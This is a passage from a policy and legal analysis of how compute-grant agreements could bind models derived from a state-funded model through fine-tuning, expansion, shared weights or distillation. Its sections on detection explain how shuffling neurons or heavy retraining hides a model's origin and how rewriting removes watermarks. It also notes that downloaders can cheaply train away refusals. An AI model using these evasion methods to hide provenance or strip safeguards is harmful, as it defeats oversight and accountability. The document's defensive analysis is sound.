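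| Four rounds by four companies | 3×10²³ each | 10% each, 40% together | Covered | Each round below |
| Continued pretraining | 1.2×10²⁴ | 40% | Covered | Above |
| New model from random weights | Any | None | Not covered | Not a modification |

The four rounds are hard to classify. Together they use exactly as much compute as the continued pretraining, and they might produce a similar model. But the criterion compares "the modification" with "the original model", and the guidelines contain no rule for adding up the work of successive companies. If each company treats the model it received as the original and includes the earlier rounds in that model's compute, the shares fall from 10 per cent for the first company to about 8 per cent for the last. A single company that split its work into four rounds would have a weaker case for counting them separately, but the guidelines don't settle that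 either.

A modifier that can't know or estimate the original compute uses a replacement threshold. For a model below the systemic-risk category, such as M, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3×10²², which is one-thirtieth of the threshold for a modifier that knows the original compute. The 1 per cent fine-tune would still fall just below the replacement threshold, but each of the four rounds would far exceed it. So whether those companies become providers could depend on whether Developer A published how much text it trained M on.

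Whether a modified model counts as new depends on who modifies it as well as how much they modify it. Under the guidelines, all later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If Developer A spends 1.2×10²⁴ operations on M, the result is still M, while an independent company that did the same work would have a new model. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes an earlier Commission draft under which a developer's own modification above the one-third threshold would also have produced a distinct model. In the final version, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, the threshold applies only to downstream actors.

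The rule seems to have come through 2026 unchanged. The EU amended the AI Act in July through the Digital Omnibus, but none of the amendments that Mayer Brown lists concerns modifiers. (Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but the Commission's page gives 18 July 2025.) *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the separate 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk as outdated. As of April, the Commission had not committed to updating it, and a change would not move M's line, which depends only on M. Enforcement has changed, however, because the Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

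### Why the same line would release Developer A

It would be a mistake to use the EU's one-third compute threshold to decide which derivative models a compute grant covers, because the threshold serves a different purpose in the AI Act. A lawyer drafting a grant might reasonably borrow it, since it is official, numerical and already familiar to developers. The agreement would then cover M and every modification of M that used no more than a third of M's original compute.

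When a modifier passes the Act's threshold, it becomes a provider with duties limited to its modification, such as documenting the new training data. The original provider keeps its duties for the original model, so the Act adds a responsible company. Under the grant, the same modification would take the modified model out of the agreement, leaving no company responsible to the state for it, because the modifier never promised the state anything. Developer A would still have to report incidents involving the old M, but its customers might have stopped using that model by then.

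The release would also come just when the state has more reason to want the safety tests repeated, because a company that puts 40 per cent more training into M probably makes it more capable.

Escaping the obligations this way would also cost little. A little over 1×10²⁴ operations would take about 690,000 GPU hours at the speed assumed for M. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that comes to roughly $1.7 million, compared with $5.2 million for the computing time in the original grant. If the grant adopted the fraction but not the rule about who does the training, Developer A could do the training itself. If it adopted both, Developer A could license M to a partner, let the partner train it past the threshold for the partner's own reasons, and license the result back.

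A state can still use the one-third figure, as long as exceeding it only adds duties. The agreement could require any company that exceeds it to run new tests on the model, while every descendant of M stays covered.

### California's two definitions

California's legislature came close to writing such a rule in SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the bill applied to "covered models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A second category, "covered model derivatives", included unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10²⁵ operations. A copy fine-tuned with at least that many operations, at a cost of more than $10 million,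 became a covered model in its own right.

That fine-tuning line is 30 per cent of the smallest covered model's compute, close to the EU's one-third threshold. A model that crossed it moved from one regulated category to the other and remained subject to the bill. The definition is also useful for drafting grants because it names unmodified copies and copies inside other software, which a lawyer thinking only about fine-tuning could easily forget. Its weakness was that it applied only to models derived from covered models. M was trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have been a covered model, and nothing a company made from it would have been a derivative.

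SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted in September 2025, has no separate category for derivatives. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting up its own training. Developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law's duties fall on developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, computing power on that scale, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model seems to have no duties under SB 53. Even after the continued pretraining, M would reach only about 4 per cent of the threshold.

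### Gaps in counting compute

Pistillo and Villalobos examined how developers could make more capable models while staying under compute thresholds. They wrote about regulation, mainly the AI Act and a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, but a grant that relied on compute thresholds would have the same gaps.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a fine-tuning loophole in which a developer takes a model trained with just less compute than a threshold and trains it further on general text, again using less compute than the threshold. If the regulator counts each run separately, neither crosses the threshold, although their total does. The AI Act largely closes this gap because it counts cumulative compute. For the United States, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, in one run or in total.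 They would ignore smaller amounts, since ordinary fine-tuning typically uses under 1 per cent and Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

The 15 per cent comes from a short calculation. In the experiments behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, a language model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and the results varied by around 1 per cent. An improvement of 2 per cent is therefore about the smallest that one can confidently tell from noise, and it requires

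0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, an increase of 14.4 per cent. By the same formula, the EU's third corresponds to an improvement of about 4 per cent, and the 1 per cent fine-tune of M to 0.15 per cent, which nobody would notice.

A 15 per cent threshold for M would be 4.5×10²³ operations. The second of the four companies that each add 3×10²³ would bring the total past that threshold, which is a clear advantage over the EU rule. But the second company has to know what the first one did, and uploaders often leave the field for that information blank.

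The formula also describes average prediction error in general training, whereas a fine-tune can target a particular task. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. For M that would be 3×10²¹ to 3×10²² operations, far below both the 15 per cent threshold and the EU's one-third threshold. A compute threshold can therefore separate heavy retraining from light adaptation without identifying which light adaptations are dangerous.

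Model expansion leaves a larger gap. Pistillo and Villalobos collected published experiments in which growing a small model into a larger one saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. In one experiment, training the small model took 1 per cent of the total, and the grown model needed about half the compute of an ordinary model to match it. Suppose a company wants a model that would take 1.2×10²⁵ operations to train from scratch, above the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If it expands M instead and saves half the compute, it spends 6×10²⁴. Adding M's own 3×10²⁴ gives a cumulative total of 9×10²⁴, just under the EU threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower that threshold for expanded models to 5×10²⁴, or to 2×10²⁴ on cautious assumptions, and this model would exceed both.

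Under a grant with the one-third line, the expanded model would count as new by a wide margin, because the company spent twice M's original compute on it. Yet M's weights saved the company 6×10²⁴ operations, also twice what the state paid for. The more M contributes to a large successor, the more clearly a compute test would put that successor outside the agreement. This example may overstate the savings, since several of the experiments used models with a few hundred million weights or fewer and a 30-billion-weight model could behave differently, but the problem remains even if the savings are smaller.

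### Duties on the companies that modify models

Covering models derived from M means placing duties on companies that never received public compute. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) considered whether regulators should place duties on anyone who modifies another company's model. They focused mainly on statutory duties in the EU and Britain, but most of their reasoning also applies to grants.

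The argument for also binding developers who modify a model is that they can undo the original developer's safeguards. The original developer may train its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a later one may train the refusal away. A later developer may also cause harm by accident, by improving the model for a legitimate use in a way that also makes it better at a dangerous one. The original developer can't foresee every such change, so rules that bind it alone may achieve little.

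Developers who modify existing models are numerous and scattered around the world, ranging from individuals to large corporations. Compliance costs are hardest on the smallest, and heavy obligations could discourage the specialised work that makes general models useful in a hospital or a court. Many modifiers also can't do what a regulator might ask, because they know too little about the underlying model to identify the risks they have added.

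Williams and colleagues concluded that regulators should issue voluntary guidance, require original developers to guard against harmful modifications, and reserve direct duties for modifiers that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That seems right for general regulation, where the state doesn't know in advance who will modify what. A compute grant is an easier case because it concerns one known model, and the state can require Developer A to hand over its test results and technical documentation with the weights, which meets much of the objection about missing information. A company that negotiates for a copy of M can also price the duties into the deal. The objection about the number of modifiers still applies in full once anyone can download M, and a state that insists on open release has to accept that it won't be able to identify most of them.

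If Developer A alone were responsible for everything customers did with M, it would have good reason to forbid fine-tuning, and the public would get less use from a model it had paid for.

### A new model trained with old lessons

Suppose Developer A uses part of its time on the state cluster to test different text mixtures and training settings, most of which it discards. It then rents a commercial cloud and trains a new model, N, from random weights with the best recipe it found. N contains nothing from M, but it might have cost far more without the grant.

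The Commission faced a similar question when it decided what to include in a model's cumulative training compute. Under its guidelines, a developer must include the compute used to train any existing weights that it merges into the new model or starts from. It can leave out compute that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that led to a more efficient method. Under that approach, the cluster's compute would not count toward N.

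There is a fair case for covering N anyway. Public money paid for the methods used to train N, and a developer that disliked its obligations could otherwise do all its research on the state's machines, train a modest M to satisfy the agreement, and train its best model elsewhere. But a rule based on know-how would have no clear limit, because everything Developer A made afterwards would draw on the same lessons, and so would the work of any engineer who left for a competitor. A court would also have to decide how much worse N would have been without the grant, which nobody can test.

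It is more practical to cover files that can move from one project to another. If N's training starts from an early saved copy of M, or reuses M's table of word representations, N has inherited weights and the ordinary test applies. An agreement could also list datasets and training code produced on the cluster, although the state would then be claiming rights in much more than a model. Text that M generates to train N counts as distillation. If the state wants the developer's next model, it should write this into the agreement as a promise by Developer A for a fixed number of years, rather than treat N as a form of M.

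### How to detect shared weights

An inheritance test depends on the state's ability to catch a company that falsely denies using M. The usual first step is to compare weights by cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely their directions match, giving 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For two unrelated matrices of 67 million weights with an average near zero, the result is almost always within a few ten-thousandths of 0. A result of 0.9 for corresponding matrices in M and a suspect model therefore rules out coincidence.

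Fine-tuning hardly changes the cosine similarity between a model's weights and those of the original. Even if later training moved the weights in an unrelated direction by a distance equal to their original length, the similarity would fall only to 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is still thousands of times the chance level.

Very heavy retraining could in principle hide a model's origin. Many developers shrink all weights slightly at each training step, perhaps by 3 parts in 100,000, to keep them from growing too large. After 100,000 steps, about 5 per cent of the original values would remain, which would still be easy to detect in a matrix of this size. After 400,000 steps, only 6 parts in a million would remain, far too little to distinguish from chance. At 16 million tokens per step, that is about the length of the 40 per cent continuation of M. This is a worst case, because developers usually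 lower the step size as they go and further training tends to preserve weights that the model relies on. Even so, the evidence in the weights fades at about the same amount of retraining at which the parties are most likely to argue over whether the model is still M.

A company can hide its source model more quickly by shuffling the neurons within a layer. Their order doesn't matter, so if the company rearranges the connected weights to match, the model behaves identically, but directly comparing its weights with the source's doesn't show that the two are related. An investigator first has to undo the shuffle, for example by giving both models the same text and pairing the neurons that respond alike.

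Investigators can also use shuffling to control false alarms. They compare the suspect model with M and with 999 shuffled versions of M. If the suspect's developer started from its own random weights, the real M has only a one in a thousand chance of being the best match. If the real M does match best, the investigators have evidence of shared weights, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. This rate holds only if nobody has scrambled the suspect model. There is no equivalent figure for missed copies, because the miss rate depends on how hard someone tried to hide them.

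A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent is acceptable in a dispute over one model but far too high for a general search. Hugging Face hosts over two million models, so scanning them all would wrongly flag about 2,000. The state also needs a copy of M for comparison and access to the suspect model's weights. If that model runs behind a website, the state can get that access only through a court or a contractual right of inspection.

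### South Korea's dispute over foreign weights

South Korea has already had to settle such an argument in a public programme. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams (LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage) to build "sovereign" AI models, and offered them support including computing power and data. The programme was to drop teams at regular evaluations, and each model was supposed to be the team's own.

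On 1 January 2026, shortly before the first evaluation was due to finish, the head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI publicly accused Upstage of building its 100-billion-parameter model, Solar Open, from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The evidence included a very high cosine similarity between certain layer-normalisation weights in the two models, which scale signals inside the network. Developers normally start these weights at 1, and they tend to stay positive. If two unrelated lists of such weights average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96, so a figure that would prove copying in an ordinary matrix is very weak evidence of it here.

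Upstage held a public session the next day to present its training logs and intermediate saved copies of the model, and the accuser soon apologised. These records were more persuasive than another comparison of finished weights would have been, because a model trained from scratch can do almost nothing early in training, unlike one built on someone else's weights. A state that might need to prove where a model came from should require recipients to keep such copies.

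The complaint against Naver Cloud was better founded. Its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the language model can process, had almost the same weights as an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models. Naver acknowledged using the outside encoder but said this was a normal engineering choice because the core of the model was its own. SK Telecom also faced questions about its model's resemblance to one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but these concerned structure and code, and the company maintained that it had trained the weights from scratch.

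On 15 January the ministry eliminated NC AI because its overall score fell short and Naver Cloud because it failed the independence requirement. The ministry allowed teams to borrow published designs but required them at least to reset the weights and train them themselves. It applied this inheritance test strictly enough to disqualify Naver Cloud's whole entry over one component.

The ministry used the test to keep out outside weights, but a compute grant would use it to trace models derived from the state's weights. A Korean team had every reason to open its logs, because it gained by showing that it had trained everything itself. A company holding a descendant of M would also gain by claiming this, but it would have every reason to keep its logs closed if the claim were false. The state would therefore need a right to inspect the logs before any dispute began.

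## Models distilled from a publicly trained model

A developer that resets and retrains every weight, as South Korea's ministry required, can still train its model on another model's answers and so acquire much of what that model has learned. This is the hardest case for a compute grant because the new model contains no copied weights, its training takes little compute, and its owner may have no relationship with either Developer A or the state.

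### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a new model, D (the student), starts with random weights and learns to imitate the responses of M (the teacher) to many prompts.

In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, D learns from M's probabilities. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure measures how far D's probabilities are from M's with the loss

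L = Σ p_M(v) × ln[p_M(v) ÷ p_D(v)],

where the sum runs over every word v, and p_M(v) and p_D(v) are the probabilities that M and D give to it. Suppose the text so far is "They let the flat to a". M gives "tenant" 0.7, "couple" 0.2 and "family" 0.1, while D gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then

L = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.18.

The loss is zero when the two models agree on every word. Training adjusts D's weights to reduce the average loss over a very large number of passages.

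D's developer can get the full list of probabilities by running M's weights, but a public website normally shows only the finished text. That text, which developers often call synthetic data, is enough for a cruder form of distillation. If M's answer is "tenant", the developer trains D to predict "tenant", as if a person had written it. One word carries less information than the whole list, but M produces "tenant" about 70 per cent of the time and "couple" about 20 per cent, so training on many answers pushes D towards the same probabilities. Hiding the probabilities therefore slows distillation but does not prevent it.

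Suppose D has 5 billion weights and its developer trains it on 5 trillion tokens. That requires 1.5×10²³ operations, 5 per cent of M's total. At the speed and rental price assumed earlier, the training takes about 104,000 GPU hours and costs about $260,000. Like any model trained from random weights, D falls outside both the inheritance test and the EU's one-third rule.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation cuts the compute needed to train a model by up to tenfold. Orca, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from OpenAI's models, took about a tenth of the compute used for ChatGPT, and MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute used for the Llama model that taught it. Tenfold looks like the upper end for a student that equals its teacher, because part of the estimate is based on students being smaller than their teachers, not on their matching the teachers' abilities. One experiment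 that compared models at equal performance found a saving of 60 per cent, or 2.5 times. Even so, a developer with access to M's answers has a large advantage over one without.

### Whom the agreement binds

Developer A is the most likely company to distil M. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. D might well be the only version of M that the public ever uses.

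In that case the state can at least sue Developer A, which signed the agreement, but the agreement covers only M. Developer A could keep M on its own servers, release D untested, and argue that it had never released M. It could also send D's weights abroad, since they aren't M's weights. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a similar way to avoid compute thresholds, in which a developer trains a large "incognito" teacher, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student that stays below the threshold. The state could prevent this by defining the covered model to include any student that Developer A trains on M's outputs. Privity would not be an obstacle, because Developer A itself would be making the promise.

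The state's position is worse if a company with the same owners as Developer A distils M, because that company is a separate legal person and promised the state nothing. The state has a claim only if Developer A undertook to make its affiliates comply, and then only against Developer A.

Developer A's contract with a licensee could require the licensee to test any student model and report incidents. Developer A has little reason to ask for this unless the compute-grant agreement contains a flow-down clause, which requires the recipient to impose the same obligations on anyone to whom it passes the model. In Britain, the licence could also let the state enforce those terms directly under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, because the licensee itself would have accepted them.

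An outsider who queries M through a public website has agreed, at most, to Developer A's terms of use. If those terms forbid distillation, Developer A can close the account or sue. The state can do neither, and Developer A may not want to pay for a lawsuit that mainly serves the state. Someone who buys a file of M's answers from that outsider hasn't even agreed to those terms.

### Rights in what the model generates

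Probably nobody owns M's answers, so property rights are unlikely to avoid these problems. Chae and colleagues consider model outputs, like weights, unlikely to qualify for copyright because they have no human author. AI companies also commonly assign any rights in the outputs to the user, so Developer A may have given away any rights it had. Even if some answers did qualify for copyright, a court would still have to decide whether D contains a copy of them or has only learned from them.

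Trade secret law is little better for Developer A, because an answer that M gives to any paying customer is hardly secret, and US federal law allows people to discover trade secrets by reverse engineering. An outsider who used false identities would be more exposed to a claim, since the law treats misrepresentation as an improper means, but Developer A would still have to identify the secret that the outsider obtained.

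Open-source licences don't settle whether a distilled model counts as a derivative. As Chae and colleagues point out, software developers have a fairly clear idea of what counts as modifying or merging code, but a much wider range of things might derive from a model, including students trained on its outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to its non-distilled models but not to its distilled ones, which carry the permissive MIT licence together with the terms of the models whose weights they started from.

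### How laws and licences have described distillation

New York came close to regulating distilled models directly through its RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most powerful models. The version in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also covered any model that a developer produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

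The definition of knowledge distillation had several loopholes. It covered only supervised learning, in which a student model imitates given answers, so it arguably excluded reinforcement learning in which the teacher model scores the student's own attempts. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have similar capabilities. The teacher also had to exceed the compute threshold, which excluded models distilled from a student.

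A larger gap was that the duties fell only on "large developers", meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. An unrelated company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have made a frontier model but would have had none of these duties. The distillation wording therefore mattered mainly for large developers that made smaller versions of large models.

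Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the distillation wording and aligned the definition with California's. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the threshold of 10²⁶ operations therefore includes later modifications to an earlier model. A student trained from random weights is not a modification of an earlier model, so it counts only if its own training passes the threshold. D's training is 0.15 per cent of the threshold.

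The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It exempts the Empire AI consortium, which provides shared computing for research in New York. If New York wanted duties to follow models trained on the consortium's computers, it would have to write those duties into Empire AI's agreements with users.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two ways to make compute thresholds apply to students. A regulator could cover students of any size whose teacher is over the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold whenever a developer uses distillation. For M, the second approach would lower the one-third line from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, and D would cross it. But a slightly smaller student would not, and the cut would depend on an uncertain estimate of how much compute distillation saves. The first approach suits a grant better, since the state already knows which teacher it cares about.

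Private licences have gone further than legislation. Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models define derivatives to include any model to which someone transfers patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs in order to make it perform similarly to Gemma, and they expressly cover the use of synthetic data. The outputs themselves are not derivatives, and Google claims no rights in them. This division is sensible because a user can publish a Gemma-written email without conditions, but a developer who trains an imitation on a million such emails must accept Gemma's terms, including the duty to pass on its use restrictions. The definition is weak because it depends on the developer's purpose, and a developer can say it used the emails to teach good grammar rather than to imitate Gemma.

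Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 prohibited using the model's outputs to improve any large language model outside the Llama family. With Llama 3.1, in 2024, Meta replaced the ban with a condition that developers may train other models on Llama's outputs, but any such model they distribute must have a name that begins with "Llama". The name shows that the model was derived from Llama. A similar rule would help a state keep track of M's students, but it wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to test or report. Meta may have preferred the condition because it is much easier to obey than a ban.

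Gemma's wording is the best starting point for a compute grant, although it binds only people who accept the terms.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that contractual bans on distillation do little to stop outsiders determined to ignore them. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. OpenAI made similar complaints. By April the White House had taken up the issue, and its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

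The practice continued after the public accusations. In September, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had found campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. The largest, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and peaked at nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. The same month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

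Anthropic found that some of the laboratories had also bought transcripts of Claude conversations for training. The transcripts came from resellers that give customers in China access to Claude, often saving their conversations without telling them. A laboratory that buys transcripts may have no contract with the developer whose model it is copying, in which case even a perfectly drafted ban would not bind it.

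Defenders of the accused companies dispute much of this. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to curb China's progress. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported that Beijing made its own accusation against US companies in July. The exchange counts come from a competitor of the accused companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures also don't measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector as a whole.

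These cases are also a hard test of contract law, because they involve foreign rivals that hid their identities. A domestic licensee with a known address and assets to lose would probably be more careful, and nobody publishes a count of companies that read a ban and obeyed it. There is strong evidence that terms of use won't stop a determined outsider, but much less evidence about how they affect affiliates and licensees.

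The US government has moved towards remedies that don't depend on a contract. According to CyberScoop, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about the campaigns on 8 September, naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes the BLADE Act, a bill introduced in August that would have the government publish a list of foreign distillers and impose export controls and financial sanctions on them. Such measures might deter a foreign company from distilling M, but they would not get D tested or do anything about domestic distillers.

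### What an investigator can prove

Comparing weights cannshow that a model was distilled from a publicly trained one, because the two models' weights never resembled each other. An investigator has to look for traces of the original model in the distilled model's behaviour, or for records of how the developer trained the distilled model.

A watermark can leave such a trace. In a common design, the software that runs M uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half before each word, then slightly raises the probability of the green words. Readers notice nothing. Ordinary text is about 50 per cent green, and a student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same green words. Suppose 51 per cent of the words in D's output are green. For a sample of n words, the excess measured in standard deviations is

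z = 0.01n ÷ √(0.25n) = 0.02√n.

With 10,000 words, z is 2, a score an unrelated model would reach about 2 per cent of the time. With 100,000 words, z is 6.3, and the chance falls below one in a billion. The investigator must discard repeated phrases, because each repeat would otherwise count as new evidence.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues detected a teacher model's watermark in students fine-tuned on its output. When they had access to the student's weights, the false-alarm probability was below 1 in 100,000, even if only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. In a 2025 experiment, they trained models from scratch on text that included watermarked test questions. They could detect the questions with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000 once training on them had raised the model's score on a science test by 5 percentage points.

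Those rates apply to developers who do nothing to hide the distillation. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) reports that targeted rewriting of the training text removed the watermark a student model would otherwise inherit, as did cancelling the watermark's effect each time the student chose a word. With the second method, the student lost little of what it had learned. Failing to detect a watermark is therefore only weak evidence that a model was not distilled, although detecting one is still strong evidence that it was. Watermarks are also poorly suited to openly released models, because the software normally adds them while choosing words, and anyone who runs M's published weights can skip that step.

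Statistical fingerprints need no advance preparation. The investigator gives many prompts to M, the suspect and unrelated models, and checks whether the suspect agrees with M unusually often. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested this approach on more than 600 models. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives. But those derivatives were adapted from another model's weights, and a student with fresh weights is likely to be harder to recognise. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied students directly and found that shared phrases were an unreliable guide to the teacher, while grammatical patterns were more useful. Its method chooses from a list of candidate teachers, so it can mislead if the real teacher isn't on the list.

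Even a correct match may have an innocent cause. If M is popular, its users will post its answers online, and a developer that collects web pages for training will pick them up without querying M. This may be one reason accusations based on a model's behaviour persuade so few people. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). Researchers replied within a day or so that evidence was lacking (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

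Records are better evidence. Developer A's logs can show who collected M's answers and how many, but not what the collector did with them. D's training records can show that, but developers seldom volunteer them. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 498 had a model card, the standard description that accompanies a model, but that developers rarely disclosed in any standard form whether distillation or synthetic data from another model had shaped their models. The state can require such disclosure from Developer A and, through Developer A, from licensees, but it needs a statute or a court order to require it from an outsider.

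### How much of M's text makes a derivative

Many developers now use some synthetic data, so a rule that covered every model trained on any text from M would soon cover models whose developers had never heard of M. The obvious alternative is a minimum share of the training text. M needs about two operations per weight to generate each token, or 6×10¹⁰. For D's 5 trillion tokens, three possible shares look like this:

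| Share of D's text from M | Tokens | Operations to generate them | With D's training, share of M's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 billion | 3×10²¹ | 5.1% |
| 20% | 1 trillion | 6×10²² | 7% |
| 90% | 4.5 trillion | 2.7×10²³ | 14% |

The last column matters because generating synthetic data counts towards a model's training compute under the AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the Act. Even at 90 per cent, where generating the text takes more compute than training D, the total is less than half the one-third threshold.

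If M produced 90 per cent of D's training data, D learned nearly everything from M, and an agreement should treat it as a derivative. The answer is less obvious at 20 per cent. If that share were enough to make D a derivative, a developer who took 20 per cent of D's data from each of five state-funded models would owe five sets of duties, the same problem that arises when someone merges several models. The content of the data also matters, because a trillion tokens of web pages that M only reformatted would pass on less of M's ability than a trillion tokens of worked solutions.

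Even a share below 1 per cent may matter. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.6 per cent of D's training text. A 1 per cent minimum would therefore exclude all three of the February campaigns, even combined. Developers usually put such material into the last stages of training, where a small amount of text has a large effect on how the model reasons and follows instructions. Excluding sensitive subjects doesn't make a small share safe, either. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student, and Anthropic found in its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a student towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

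A better test is how the developer got the text and where in training it used it. An agreement could cover a student if its developer deliberately collected M's outputs for training and they made up, say, more than half of the text in any one training stage. That would cover D if M's outputs were 90 per cent of its training text. It would also cover D at 1 per cent if those 50 billion tokens formed most of its final stage, but not if they were scattered through ordinary web pages. The developer knows these facts, and an inspector can check them in the training records. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and a developer could split a stage in two to dilute M's share, so the agreement would have to define a stage carefully.

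Derivation also needs a downstream limit, because D can become a teacher. If each model takes 20 per cent of its text from the one before, M's indirect share falls to 4 per cent in D's student and 0.8 per cent in the next. New York's 2025 text covered only one generation, which is reasonable for outside companies, since a company can find out where its own data came from but often not where its supplier's did. That limit would be too generous for Developer A, which could distil M into a throwaway model, distil that into the product it wanted to sell, and owe the state nothing. Developer A's promise should therefore cover every later generation that it or its affiliates train, while an outside company should answer only for a student that it trained directly on M's outputs.

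## Obligations after the weights are published

Once Developer A publishes M's weights, anyone can run, alter or distil M on their own machines. Outsiders no longer need to send millions of prompts through Developer A's service to distil it, so Developer A cannot stop them by closing their accounts.

A state that demands open release can therefore end up with a contradictory agreement. Suppose the state added open release to Developer A's three promises. Publishing M would break Developer A's promise about transfers abroad, because the first foreign download would send the weights abroad. The state would have to consent to publication, and would then have no say over where M goes.

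### Which duties outlast publication

Developer A can complete testing and documentation before release, so the state can require both in full. The agreement should bar publication until the state has accepted the results, because a test that finds a dangerous ability a week after release is of little use. The tests also have to cover more than they would for a private model, because downloaders can train away M's refusals, usually with far less computing than the 1 per cent fine-tune described earlier. Developer A should therefore remove the refusals from a copy and test that version too.

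Developer A can still report incidents after release, but it has logs only for the copies it runs. It would hear about other incidents from news reports or from users who write in. It can therefore realistically promise to report incidents it "learns of", but not every incident involving M. Developer A can also maintain M by publishing corrected versions, though nobody has to install them and the old copies keep working.

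Only the people who hold copies of M can obey limits on its use or retest it after modifying it. If a company fine-tunes M to answer patients' questions, Developer A may not know that the new version exists. The state can bind that company only through a statute or the terms on which Developer A released M.

### How a public licence passes terms on

Permissive public licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the licence text and the credits, and anyone may release a modified version under other terms. Copyleft licences, the best known of which is the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a modified version to license it on the same terms and, as Ajibode and colleagues note, to disclose the source code. Each recipient of a GPL program gets permission directly from the original copyright holder, so a middleman who leaves out the licence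 doesn't change the terms. But a state can't simply add a list of forbidden uses to the GPL, because version 3 lets recipients remove most added restrictions.

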